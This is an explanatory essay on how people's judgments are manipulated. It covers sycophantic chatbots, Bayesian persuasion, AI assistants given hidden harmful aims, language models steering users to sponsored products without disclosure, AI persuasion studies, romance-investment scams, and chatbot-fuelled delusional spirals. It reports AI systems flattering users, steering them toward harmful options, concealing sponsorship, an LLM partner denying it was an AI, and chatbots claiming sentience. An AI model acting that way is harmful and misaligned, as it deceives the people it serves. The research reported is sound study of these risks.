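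The Reddit figures also show that such approval is weak evidence. Suppose a man thinks he is equally likely to have been right or wrong in a quarrel, and that the Reddit majority judges these cases correctly. The average model approves of 51% of people who were in the wrong. Even if it approved of everyone who was in the right, its approval would only about double his odds, raising his chance of being right from 50% to at most 66%. The models varied a lot, however. According to The Decoder, Gemini approved of 18% of those posters, so its approval could raise his chance to as much as 85%. Qwen approved of 79%, so its approval could raise his chance to only 56%.

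### How flattering replies changed people's judgments

Cheng and colleagues then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two, people imagined being in a dispute where Reddit readers had judged them to be in the wrong. They read a reply that either affirmed their behaviour or agreed with Reddit, and then wrote to the other person. In the third, people spent eight rounds discussing a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a critical chatbot.

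The table shows how much higher or lower people's ratings were after affirming replies than after critical ones, on seven-point scales.

| | Imagined dispute, tone varied (804 people) | Imagined dispute, source varied (801) | Real conflict (800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
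| Trust in the adviser's ability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Likelihood of returning for advice | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Participants rated their belief in being right 62%, 43% and 25% higher after affirming replies than after critical ones, and their willingness to make amends 28%, 21% and 10% lower. The effects were smallest for real conflicts, perhaps because people had their own memories of what happened. In letters to the other person, 75% of participants who had received critical replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received affirming ones.

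Whether the reply sounded warm or cool and machine-like made no significant difference to how people judged the dispute. People trusted the reply less and rated it lower when they were told it came from an AI than when they thought a human had written it, but it influenced them just as much.

Many participants described the sycophantic chatbots as "objective", "fair" or "honest". In the experiment that varied the source, the effects were stronger among people who saw the adviser as more objective. Participants seem to have enjoyed the approval and also taken it as an impartial judgment. The affirming replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view, so participants had less reason to doubt it.

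The experiments compared affirming replies with critical ones and had no neutral reply, because people tended to read neutral replies as mild approval. The results therefore don't establish whether flattery made people more stubborn than they would have been without advice or criticism made them more apologetic. Some people in the third experiment were presumably right about their own conflicts, so the critical chatbot would have misled them. Only the imagined disputes came with an outside verdict, so only the responses to those disputes show people moving away from one.

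The experiments also measured intentions after a single exchange, so they can't show whether people went on to lose friends or how talking to a flattering chatbot every day affects someone.

Developers train chatbots partly on users' approval, and users approve of being told they are right, so chatbots can end up flattering users even if no one at the company intends it. This could still be manipulation on Klenk's view, which doesn't require intent.

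### How much should a chatbot agree?

Shaoshuai Meng, a biologist at Peking University, responded to the study in *Science* with a letter, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*. Meng accepts that the study shows a causal effect on behaviour, but raises questions about its methods and how to interpret its findings. The letter describes sycophancy as "a predictable by-product" of training on what users prefer (quoted in the blog Simanaitis Says, 2026).

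In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response*, Cheng and colleagues agree that the right human comparison depends on the chatbot's role, and that any single human baseline is therefore imperfect. People use the same system as an adviser, an editor, an assistant and a neutral outsider, and expect different amounts of agreement from each.

This weakens the prevalence figures more than the experiments. A person who wants help wording a difficult letter hasn't asked whether he should send it. A helpful editor might reasonably say nothing about that, and it would be odd to call this flattery. But the participants who called a sycophantic chatbot objective had mistaken support for a judgment, and they would still have been mistaken under a different human baseline.

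People may not need constant agreement to like a chatbot. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) suggests that in sensitive conversations, the reply people like best may acknowledge their feelings and also give constructive criticism. A language model wrote the replies for the study, so they may not resemble those people get in practice. If the finding holds up, companies that made their chatbots more candid would lose less popularity than Cheng's comparison of approval with disapproval implies.

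### Warnings, words for refusing and ringing back

Warning labels seem to be a weak defence against flattery. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) compared unlabelled replies with replies that carried one of three warnings. The warnings changed what people thought of the AI but didn't reduce its influence on them. Cheng similarly found that people trusted an AI less than a human but followed it just as much.

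Asking for advice in a way that makes approval more informative may work better. A man could describe his quarrel without saying which of the two people he is, so that the chatbot can't simply take his side. He could also ask it for the strongest case against him, since the flattering replies tended to omit the other person's point of view. Cheng's experiments didn't test either method.

In *Giving people the words to say no leads them to feel freer*, Schlund, Sommers and Bohns (2024) repeated the awkward phone request and told all the students that they could refuse. They also told half of them what to say if they wanted to refuse, such as "I'd rather not". Across the two main experiments, with 497 students, those who were given the words felt somewhat freer to refuse (by 0.27 standard deviations).

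It is less clear that they refused more often. The share who handed over their phones was 70% with the words and 80% without in the first experiment, and 78% and 83% in the second. Neither difference was statistically significant. A pilot with 38 students found a much bigger drop, from 95% to 58%, but small samples often exaggerate effects. Schlund and colleagues note that a charity might welcome a method that makes donors feel freer without reducing donations. For the target, this is a mixed result, because in earlier versions of the experiment most people complied while saying they would have preferred not to.

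The obvious remedy for forged authority is to check the request through a second channel that the requester doesn't control. The accountant could end the call and ring the director on the number in the company directory. Calling a number from the suspicious message wouldn't help, because the fraudster might answer. Suppose fraudsters can fake the video call at will but can intercept her return call in only one in 200 frauds. If a genuine director always confirms his own requests, a confirmation reduces the odds of fraud from 1:9 to 1:1,800. A call like this would probably have exposed the Arup fraud.

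These odds are invented, and they apply only if she makes the call. The phone experiments suggest that many people won't if it means openly doubting someone senior. A company can remove much of the embarrassment by requiring a return call for every large or unusual payment, whoever requests it. Calling back then doesn't accuse anyone, and the accountant doesn't have to decide whether this director seems trustworthy. The rule has to apply to the real finance director even on his busiest day, because a fraudster will claim there is no time to call back.

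## How hidden facts and hidden motives distort a decision

When the accountant rings her director, she learns something she could not have worked out by thinking carefully about the call. Rest, calm and quiet help people who are tired, frightened or distracted, but they don't supply missing facts. Even a rested, calm and attentive person can reason well and still choose badly if someone else controls what information he has.

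The assistant at the phone counter may know more than the customer about the policy, for example that the insurer rejects most claims for cracked screens. He may also have aims the customer doesn't know about, such as earning a commission on each sale. And he may know something useful about the customer, who mentioned that he dropped his last two phones. A customer who doesn't know about the rejected claims overvalues the policy, and one who doesn't know about the commission gives the assistant's advice too much weight. What the assistant knows about the customer helps him choose what to say, though it misleads nobody by itself.

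A customer's ability to tell good policies from bad ones depends on the evidence available as well as on the customer's judgment. If nothing customers can see distinguishes the two, d′, the measure of that ability, is 0 for all of them, however hard they concentrate.

### A seller who knows more than the buyer

Economists study this situation with the Bayesian persuasion model, which Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow introduced in 2011. "Bayesian" means that the person receiving information updates their beliefs by the rules of probability. *Commitment and Randomization in Communication* (2024) describes the standard example, in which a prosecutor designs an investigation to persuade a judge to convict a defendant who is guilty with probability 0.3. The example also applies to a seller, with the same numbers.

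Suppose 30 of every 100 offers are good. The buyer gains £1 by accepting a good offer and loses £1 by accepting a bad one, so he should accept only if an offer has at least a 0.5 chance of being good. Without more information, he refuses every offer. If the seller praised only the good offers, the buyer would accept those 30 and gain £30.

The seller wants more sales than that, so he praises every good offer and a share q of the bad ones. When the buyer hears praise, the chance that the offer is good is

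0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7q).

This is at least 0.5 as long as q is no more than 3/7. At exactly 3/7, the seller praises 30 good offers and 30 bad ones, and the buyer accepts all 60. (The model assumes that a buyer who is exactly undecided says yes.)

The buyer knows the seller's rule and reasons correctly. *Trust-Aware Embodied Bayesian Persuasion for Mixed-Autonomy* (2025) makes the same point about the judge, who knows that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions and still has good reason to convict. But the buyer's £30 gain on the good offers only cancels his £30 loss on the bad ones, so he ends up no better off than if the seller had told him nothing.

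A buyer who takes all praise as honest does much worse, because the seller can praise all 100 offers and the buyer will accept them all, including the 70 bad ones.

| What the seller praises | The buyer | Good accepted | Bad accepted | Buyer's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Knows the odds | 0 | 0 | £0 |
| Good offers only | Knows the rule | 30 | 0 | +£30 |
| Good offers and 3/7 of bad ones | Knows the rule | 30 | 30 | £0 |
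| Everything | Takes praise as honest | 30 | 70 | −£40 |
| Good offers and 1/7 of bad ones | Knows the rule and insists on a 75% chance | 30 | 10 | +£20 |

The last row shows that a buyer can benefit from setting a stricter threshold. The largest share of offers the seller can get accepted is 0.3 divided by the buyer's threshold, which is 60% for a threshold of 0.5 and 40% for 0.75. To sell anything to the stricter buyer, the seller has to make his praise more reliable. The buyer gains £20 without getting any better at judging offers himself. But he has to stick to his rule and turn down some offers that would benefit him on average.

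The standard model also assumes that the seller can commit to a rule. Without that commitment, a salesman would be tempted to praise everything, and an alert buyer would ignore him. But *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025) shows that a seller who can run tests and withhold the results may do just as well without committing, even when the buyer suspects him of withholding. One condition is that the buyer can punish silence, for instance by refusing to buy.

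### When selective disclosure becomes manipulation

Nobody can mention every fact, and people expect a seller to dwell on the good ones. It would be odd to call a seller manipulative for praising 3/7 of the bad offers if the buyer knows he does this. He profits from knowing more, but he doesn't impair the buyer's judgment. The seller who praises everything relies on the buyer's false belief that praise means quality, so he is a manipulator on the trickery account. He may not have to lie, since most bad policies have something good about them.

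One test of a seller's choice of facts is whether it would still persuade the buyer if the buyer knew how the seller had chosen them. A leaflet that lists what an insurance policy covers probably passes, because customers know that the exclusions are in the small print. But if a customer asks whether the policy covers cracked screens, a sales assistant might truthfully say yes and leave out that the insurer rejects most of those claims. That answer fails the test because it works only if the customer assumes the assistant would have mentioned something so relevant.

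The test doesn't settle every case. A friend who hides her plans for a surprise party fails it, though few people would mind. The test is also better suited to missing facts than to framing. Gorin's doctor, whose choice of wording led his patient to decline treatment, might pass it, because the patient has all the facts and the wording could still affect her after he explained why he chose it.

How much an omission misleads also depends on what the target can reasonably expect. A customer discounts what a salesman says but relies on a doctor, or on an assistant he has asked for a neutral comparison, so the same omission from either of them misleads him more. If an insurance leaflet never mentions theft, an experienced customer will guess that the policy doesn't cover it. A first-time buyer may not know that some policies cover theft, so he may not notice the omission. On Klenk's view, a seller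 is manipulating if he doesn't care which of these two customers he is talking to.

Checking whether each statement is true won't reveal that a chatbot is steering people towards a product. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) argues that a chatbot can do this with answers that contain no errors. In line with that, *Ads that Talk Back* (2024) reports that language models instructed to slip advertisements into their answers scored only about 2% lower on some standard tests.

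### Assistants with hidden aims

A customer who suspects that a policy has gaps can read it. If he follows someone's recommendation instead, he needs to know what that person wants.

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, gave 233 people imaginary problems to solve with an AI assistant. Some chose a product to buy, such as a fitness tracker or a weight-loss drug, and others decided how to handle a personal difficulty, such as a quarrel with a close friend. Each problem had one best option and three harmful ones. One harmful option, for example, had a low initial price but subscription fees that eventually took the buyer over budget. Participants rated the options before and after talking to the assistant for at least ten turns.

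All the assistants ran on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. The neutral assistant had instructions to serve the user's interests. One manipulative assistant had a secret scoring system that gave it 100 points for steering the user to a particular harmful option, 50 for either of the other two, and none for the best option. A second had the same scoring system and a list of established manipulation tactics.

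| | Neutral | Hidden aim | Hidden aim and list of tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases: switched to a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Purchases: switched to the best option | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Personal difficulties: switched to a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Personal difficulties: switched to the best option | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |

These figures come from the paper's results section. Its abstract gives different figures for harmful purchases, 35.8% for the neutral assistant and 62.3% for the one with a hidden aim, but the gap is large in both sets.

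People who talked to the manipulative assistants switched to harmful options more often and to the best option less often. They therefore became worse at telling good options from bad ones, since greater willingness to switch alone would have led them to switch to both more often.

The trial doesn't fully support Sabour and colleagues' conclusion that a hidden objective is enough to cause harm, which they base on the list of tactics making little difference. Even the assistant without the list had instructions to consider the weaknesses that went with each user's personality before replying, and GPT-4o could presumably use plenty of tactics without a list. No assistant openly declared a harmful aim, so we can't tell from the trial how much the secrecy mattered. The results do suggest that making a manipulative assistant takes little expertise. The choices were hypothetical, though, and people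 might be more careful with their own money.

Most participants didn't seem to notice anything wrong. Among those choosing purchases, 87% found the assistant with a hidden aim helpful, compared with 97.5% for the neutral one. In their feedback, 13% volunteered that the first assistant might have an ulterior motive. This rose to 29% with the list of tactics, so the tactics may have made the motive easier to spot without changing more decisions.

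### Commercial steering by chatbots

Advertising gives chatbot companies a reason to favour some products over others. According to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI's New Business Model* (2026), OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would test advertisements on ChatGPT's free and $8-a-month tiers in the United States. OpenAI promised to label the advertisements clearly and keep them separate from the answers.

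Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, tested what could happen without that separation. They had 23 language models act as flight-booking assistants and suggested, but did not insist, that they favour airlines that paid the company a commission. Each model could recommend a cheap flight or a sponsored one that cost almost twice as much. Eighteen of the 23 recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so 83% of the time and Claude 4.5 Opus 28%.

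A model that seldom favours the sponsor may still fail to disclose the sponsorship. In another test, Claude 4.5 Opus did not disclose it 98% of the time, and GPT-5.1 did not 89% of the time.

The requests were simulated, with no human customers, and the companies have since released newer models that may behave differently. Portfolio's *Megbízhatunk-e a chatbot ajánlásában, ha közben reklámbevételt termel?* (2026), a Hungarian news article about the study, adds that ChatGPT currently places advertisements outside the text of its answers. Wu and colleagues have evidence of a risk, but they don't claim that ChatGPT steers its users in this way.

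An advertisement that a model can read may influence its answer even if the advertisement doesn't appear there. HealthDay's *AI Health Advice Can Be Influenced By Drug Advertising, Study Warns* (2026) describes a test of 12 models on 33 medical scenarios. Researchers placed a clearly labelled drug advertisement just before some of the clinical cases. The models selected the advertised drug 48% of the time with the advertisement and 35% without it, and they cited the advertisement as part of their reasoning in only 30% of responses. They didn't become more likely to recommend treatments that lacked evidence. A patient could therefore get sensible advice and not know that an advertiser had influenced it.

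The best evidence of the effect on buyers comes from Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*. They asked 2,012 regular ebook readers to choose a book from a large catalogue, using either a search page or a chatbot. A computer randomly chose a fifth of the books on display as "sponsored", so these were no better or worse than the rest on average. The detection score in the table is the share of the books a participant named as promoted that were actually sponsored. Participants who noticed no bias scored zero.

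| | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot that tried to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with labels and a warning | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot that tried to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Switching from a search page to a chatbot made little difference to how often people chose sponsored books unless the chatbot actively promoted them. Hiding the promotion reduced sponsored choices by about a third, but people still chose sponsored books far more often than when those books were placed at the top of a list.

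The persuasive chatbots seldom made things up. They wrote longer and warmer descriptions of the sponsored books, added caveats to the other books, or described those others in a few flat words. Participants were most likely to choose a sponsored book when the chatbot had criticized or neglected the alternatives. The researchers didn't control which tactics the chatbots used, so this is only a correlation, but it is consistent with selective disclosure. Readers can discount praise that sounds excessive, but they can't easily tell when a book with a dull one-line description would have suited them better.

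### What knowledge of the target adds

Salespeople adjust their pitch to the customer, and a chatbot could do the same for millions of people at once. Sandra Matz and colleagues reported in 2024 that language models were more persuasive when they could tailor their writing to the reader. Francesco Salvi and colleagues reported the same in a 2025 study of debates with GPT-4.

A much larger project found that personalisation made language models only slightly more persuasive. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 19 models argue for political positions in conversations with 76,977 British adults. In some conversations, the models were given the person's initial opinion and the reasons for it. In others, they were also given details such as age, gender and party. Personalisation moved opinions by an extra 0.43 percentage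 points on average, and no method added more than 1 point.

Personalised wording may matter more for products than for politics, since people differ a lot in what they want from a book or a phone. In the ebook experiment, participants were more likely to choose a sponsored book when the chatbot had linked it to their tastes, though neglecting the alternatives was a stronger predictor. Personal data may therefore still be useful to sellers, despite the political results.

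A manipulator can use knowledge of a target for more than adjusting the wording. *Regret-Minimizing Bayesian Persuasion* (2021) points out that the standard model assumes the seller knows exactly what the buyer wants. To see why that knowledge matters, suppose half of all buyers accept an offer if it has a 50% chance of being good, and the other half insist on 75%. A seller who can't tell them apart does best by praising only 1/7 of the bad offers, and both groups then accept 40% of offers. If he praised 3/7 of the bad ones, the strict buyers would walk away and the average acceptance rate would fall to 30%.

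Once the seller can tell the two kinds of buyer apart, he can praise 3/7 of the bad offers to the easygoing buyers and keep the more reliable rule for the strict ones. His average rises to 50%. The easygoing buyers used to gain £20 per 100 offers because the strict buyers' demands kept the seller fairly honest with everyone, but now they gain nothing. The seller can use the same words of praise with both groups, so an experiment that tested only personalised wording would miss this effect.

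Wu and colleagues found that language models can also adjust their offer to how wealthy a user seems. On average, the models recommended the expensive flight 64% of the time to users who seemed well off and 49% of the time to those who seemed poor. The users don't know that the chatbot's guess about their income affected its advice, though one could defend the difference as considerate because richer travellers mind the cost less.

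### Persuasion by volume of information

In the political experiments, how a model used information mattered more than what it knew about the person. Models simply told to be persuasive moved opinions by 8.3 points, while those told to provide facts and evidence moved them by 10.6. Across persuasion strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated with a further shift of about 0.3 points.

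About 81% of the models' claims were accurate, but telling some models to use more facts made them less reliable. When a March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The errors seem to have been a by-product of saying more, because telling one model to invent information made it less accurate but no more persuasive.

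Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI systems with skilled people, mostly on British political questions. Talking to an AI moved opinions by about 13 points more than a chat about something unrelated. By the same measure, ordinary online workers moved opinions by 4.7 points, professional canvassers by 6.9, and elite debaters by 8.3. The debaters included four world champions and had about eight hours of paid preparation. After further coaching, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place, they reached 9.7 points.

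The AI's advantage seems to have come mostly from speed and length. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited it to human length and speed, its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it did no better than the coached debaters.

Participants appeared largely unable to tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. The share of inaccurate claims in a conversation barely correlated (0.05) with their sense that their partner had lied or made things up. Participants had only minutes to assess dozens of statements, and few could have already known which were true.

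Being more persuasive than a debater isn't in itself manipulation, and if the claims are true, the listener may come away better informed. But he has heard only one side, and a long list of true facts can still mislead him if it omits the facts against that side. He may also take the length of the list as a sign that the case is strong.

In another experiment, the AI also did better than human canvassers at increasing donations. Participants talked to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that used to raise money for Save the Children, and could then give the charity some of a £1 bonus. Compared with an unrelated chat, the AI raised the average donation by 21p and the canvassers by 7p.

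When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision. The experiments used text conversations between strangers, so they don't show how an AI would compare with a trusted friend or an experienced salesman in person.

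### Do labels and disclosures help?

Telling people what was hidden from them may not be enough to prevent bad choices. In the ebook experiment, warning participants that the chatbot would promote some products, and marking those products "Sponsored", reduced sponsored choices only from 61.2% to 55.5%. The difference wasn't statistically significant, and with about 400 people in each group, the results are roughly compatible with anything from no reduction to one of 12 points. The two groups also took part in separate studies a few weeks apart, which makes the comparison less reliable. Even a 12-point reduction would have left the labelled chatbot selling far more sponsored books than the search page did.

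Sponsorship didn't make a book worse, so people could reasonably pick a sponsored one. But even participants who saw the sponsorship labels seem to have lacked some information they cared about. Participants chose whether to keep their book or swap it for $1, once before the researchers explained the experiment and again after learning which books the chatbot had promoted and why. The share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in all three groups with a persuasive chatbot, including the group that had seen labels throughout.

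Labeling messages as AI-written also hasn't been found to make them less persuasive, according to earlier research cited in Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 paper. Cheng's experiments with flattering replies gave a similar result.

A label that reveals someone's motive doesn't supply the facts they left out because of it. The buyer who knows the seller praises 3/7 of bad offers still accepts 30 bad ones, because he can't tell which they are. A participant who sees "Sponsored" beside one book still has only a dull sentence about the others. The label may make him warier, which raises his threshold, but it doesn't help him tell a good book from a bad one.

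Companies may not volunteer even this much. *LLMAdBench* (2026) cites research in which users often failed to recognise personalised advertisements inside chatbot answers and sometimes preferred the answers that didn't disclose them, which may give companies a reason not to disclose. Regulation can change that incentive. Wu and colleagues note that US regulators already consider it deceptive to present a ranking as objective without revealing that it depends on payment.

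Asking for the missing facts may work better than a label. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated the flight test with 12 models and tried short requests a customer could add. The most effective one, which asked for a table, cut sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 on average across ten open-source models, and to zero for two OpenAI models. A table presumably helps because it puts the two prices side by side. However, the models had only a gentle instruction to favour the sponsor, and a company that gave a firmer one or withheld the prices might get round the request.

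The customer also has to know what to ask for. At the phone counter, a table of prices wouldn't show that the insurer rejects most claims for cracked screens. He would need to see the share of claims the insurer pays, and he might not think to ask for that until it had rejected his own claim.

Salvi and colleagues suggest independent audits and a separation between a chatbot's recommendations and its operator's commercial aims. A simpler check, proposed in the drug study, is to give a model the same questions with and without the advertisement and compare the answers. Patients can't easily do this, because they see only one answer and may not know whether the model was given an advertisement first.

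## How the mechanisms combine over time

In a romance-investment scam, a stranger becomes the target's friend or partner online and then steers him towards a fake investment, usually in cryptocurrency. Some researchers avoid the scam's other name, "pig butchering", because it demeans the victims. Unlike buying bad phone insurance, which is a single poor decision, the scam involves dozens of decisions over weeks or months, and each answer the target gives changes how he judges the next request.

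Researchers learn how these scams unfold mainly from people who describe them afterwards. According to *Victim as a Service* (2025), there is no known collection of scam transcripts. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan et al., 2025) draws on interviews with 5 victims and 145 insiders from scam operations in Southeast Asia. Most of the insiders were low-level workers, and most of those workers had been trafficked.

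### From the first message to the last payment

The victim in this example is invented, but his case follows the stages that Gressel and colleagues and the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) describe. Each stage leaves a consent signal, an observable sign of agreement such as a reply or a payment.

He is a 52-year-old surveyor whose marriage ended last year. One evening he gets a friendly text that seems meant for someone else. He writes back to say so, the sender apologises, and they start chatting. He is lonely, and he doesn't know that she is approaching many other people the same way. He can still check almost anything, and he would lose nothing by stopping. His reply is the only consent signal so far, but it matters to the scammers because they are deciding whom to pursue. Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that they drop people who have little money, seldom answer or keep raising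 doubts.

For the next two months they message each other every day on a private app. His main vulnerability is now his attachment to her. Her status also influences him, because she seems rich and knowledgeable about money. He could insist on meeting her in person, which would tell him more than a short video call, since insiders said that face-swapping software was routine in such calls. By the end of this stage they have exchanged thousands of messages, many in conversations he started. *An Explorative Study of Pig Butchering Scams* (Acharya and Holz, 2024) examined 2,570 victims' accounts, and 1,427 of them described how the scammer had built a relationship.

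When she mentions her investments, he asks about them. He puts £500 into the platform she uses, sees a profit and withdraws £100 as a test. The money arrives, which feels like proof. But scammers often allow small withdrawals early on, so the test would probably have succeeded whether or not the platform was real. He knows only what the platform shows him, though he could still look the company up in the financial regulator's register or ask an adviser she didn't recommend. The consent signal is a small payment, followed by what looks like a sensible check.

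The profits on his screen grow, and she tells him about an opportunity that closes on Friday. Excited and short of time, he tries to send £20,000. His bank holds the payment and asks whether he is sure. If he explained how he found the platform, someone there might recognise the fraud. Instead he says, truthfully, that he has used it for weeks and has taken money out. He is sincere in reassuring the bank, because he believes the investment is real. In 2025 the FBI contacted 3,780 victims of cryptocurrency investment fraud, and 78% didn't know they were being scammed.

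Finally he tries to withdraw everything. The platform shows a balance of £31,000 but demands £3,000 in tax before releasing it. He is afraid of losing his savings and worn out by arguing with customer support. He could ask why the platform can't deduct the tax from the balance, but he pays, and the platform asks for another fee. Contact ends when he has no more to send. He may make another payment later, because other fraudsters offer to recover victims' money.

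### How one stage prepares the next

The stages are well documented, but the account of how each one affects the next rests mostly on reasoning.

Suppose that before he makes the large payment, his sister tells him it sounds like a fraud. If he believes her, he loses the woman he hopes to live with. He also has a seemingly good reason to discount the warning, because he has talked to the woman every day and his sister has never met her. Attachment can therefore make him demand much stronger evidence for the warning than for the investment.

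Outside warnings sometimes work. The FBI estimates that its notifications in 2025 saved victims about $226 million, or roughly $60,000 per person contacted. That figure depends on guesses about what people would otherwise have sent, but some cases are fairly concrete, such as that of a woman who was about to sell her house to invest $500,000. An agency that already knows about the fraud may be harder to dismiss than a worried relative.

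Secrecy prevents many warnings. If he told three friends about the scam, and each independently had an even chance of recognising it, the chance that at least one would do so is 87.5%. If he tells nobody, it is zero. Moving to a private app also takes the conversation away from any safety checks on the site where it began. Without these warnings and checks, he is worse at telling a real investment from a false one, however carefully he thinks about what he knows.

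Earlier payments make doubt costly in two ways. Giving up means admitting that the money is gone, which is painful, and the false balance makes another payment look like a good bet. If B is the balance, f the fee and p the chance that paying will release the money, then paying seems worthwhile when

p × B > f.

With a balance of £31,000 and a fee of £3,000, p only has to be above about 10% for paying to seem worthwhile. He could think the platform is probably a fraud and still pay, without making any mistake in his arithmetic. The scammers could lower the chance he needed to about 5% just by typing in a balance of £62,000.

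The surveyor formed his opinion of the woman during weeks when he had no money at risk. Pantazi's experiment suggests that learning the stakes after forming a belief does little to change it, so the later danger to his savings may not make him doubt her.

### When the mechanisms work against one another

Adding another form of pressure doesn't always make a scam more effective. If the woman had demanded £20,000 on the first evening, the surveyor would probably have blocked her. Urgency leaves the target less time to check a request, but also gives them a reason to suspect it. In Sabour's trial, giving a manipulative assistant a list of tactics made more people suspect a hidden motive but didn't lead more people to choose badly.

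Kindness can also arouse suspicion. One participant in Gressel's trial briefly suspected that her partner was an AI because the replies were so nice and caring. When she asked, her partner denied it, and she believed the denial.

Fatigue can work against a scammer, because a tired target may not bother to open an account, buy cryptocurrency and send it to an unfamiliar address. Distraction can also backfire when the scammer wants the target to study an impressive but false record of profits, because a distracted person may not take it in.

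### Could a language model run the scam?

From late 2024 onwards, Gressel and colleagues asked 34 scam industry insiders about AI. All of them said they used ChatGPT in their daily work, mostly to translate messages, improve their tone and draft replies. In one Myanmar operation with about 300 staff, 87% worked on first contact and building relationships, which is mostly done by text. But no insider described an AI system running a whole scam. They said trafficked workers were still cheaper, and senior staff handled the large payments. Gressel's team found the insiders through charities, survivor networks and field contacts, so they may not represent the whole industry.

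To test whether an LLM could build the necessary trust, the researchers recruited volunteers for what they described as a study of online relationships. Each volunteer messaged two partners on WhatsApp for seven days, spending at least 15 minutes a day with each. One partner was a person and the other was a system built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, but the volunteers thought both were human. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app.

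Thirty-two people started the main study and 22 finished. Participants trusted the LLM more than the human partners overall (p = 0.007). The gap was clear for emotional trust but not statistically significant for how reliable the partner seemed. The LLM persuaded 46% of the volunteers to install its app, compared with 18% for the human partners.

Those percentages correspond to about 10 and 4 people. On a standard exact test, that difference would be statistically significant only if all four who installed the app recommended by the human had also installed the one recommended by the LLM. The LLM recommended a productivity app and the humans a puzzle app, so some volunteers may simply have preferred the productivity app. The human partners were university recruits with six hours of training, so the trial doesn't show that an LLM can outdo an experienced scammer. Installing a free app is also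 weak evidence that someone would send his savings, and a week is short compared with a real scam.

When the researchers revealed that one partner was an LLM, 20 of the 22 volunteers correctly identified which one. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight, but the volunteers may have already noticed enough to tell the partners apart and never had a reason to ask which was human. Scam victims may likewise have the evidence in front of them but no reason yet to doubt the other person.

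Software that checks one message at a time has trouble with such conversations. Three commercial filters detected none of the simulated romance scams the researchers gave them, because the messages looked like ordinary friendliness.

### What the FBI's loss figures count

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received reports of $20.9 billion in losses in 2025. Investment fraud of all kinds accounted for $8.65 billion, and the report puts losses from cryptocurrency investment fraud at $7.2 billion. Confidence and romance fraud, a separate category, accounted for $929 million.

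None of these figures gives the total lost to romance-investment scams. The FBI assigns each complaint only one crime type, so the surveyor's loss would count as either investment fraud or romance fraud. Both categories also include other crimes, such as investment schemes with no personal relationship and calls from people pretending to be a grandchild in trouble.

The totals cover only what people report. Gizmodo's *Crypto Investment Scams Were the Most Costly Type of Fraud* (2026) notes that many victims never contact the FBI, so real losses are probably far larger. Reported investment losses rose by 32% from 2024 to 2025 and complaints rose by 52%, which may reflect more fraud, a greater willingness to report it, or both.

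Investment complaints that mentioned AI accounted for $632 million. This figure is a poor measure of AI's contribution, because victims often can't tell whether a scammer used AI, and because the label covers any reference to AI, which could include a fake investment in an AI company.

### Harm without a fraudster

A similar process can happen when nobody is trying to steal anything. In the Stanford-led study *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) analysed 391,562 messages between chatbots and 19 users who had reported psychological harm, or whose families had reported it. In these "delusional spirals", the chatbot often encouraged or helped develop the user's false beliefs. Some users thought they had made revolutionary discoveries in physics, and others thought the chatbot was conscious. One user died by suicide.

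The chatbots attributed great importance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5% of their messages. In 21.2% they claimed or implied that they were sentient, which includes claims to have feelings. The paper puts sycophancy in general at over 80% of chatbot messages in one place and over 70% in another. This broad category includes summarising what the user has just said, which isn't necessarily flattery.

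These rates may be too high because a language model labelled the messages. In a check on 280 randomly chosen messages, ten for each of the 28 behaviours in the study, the model identified the behaviour in 49 messages, while a majority of human raters identified it in only 25. The model's accuracy varied between behaviours, so halving every rate would be wrong.

Some of the conversations resemble the surveyor's. All 19 users expressed romantic interest in the chatbot or friendship towards it. One user showed the chatbot articles and statements from acquaintances that contradicted the user's belief in its sentience. The chatbot dismissed them and persuaded the user that discovering its sentience had put the user in danger. Attachment and the loss of independent information can therefore reinforce each other without anyone planning it.

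Moore and colleagues found that conversations continued more than twice as long after messages expressing romantic interest as after other messages. Such messages may keep people talking, but people who are already absorbed in a conversation may also be more likely to write them.

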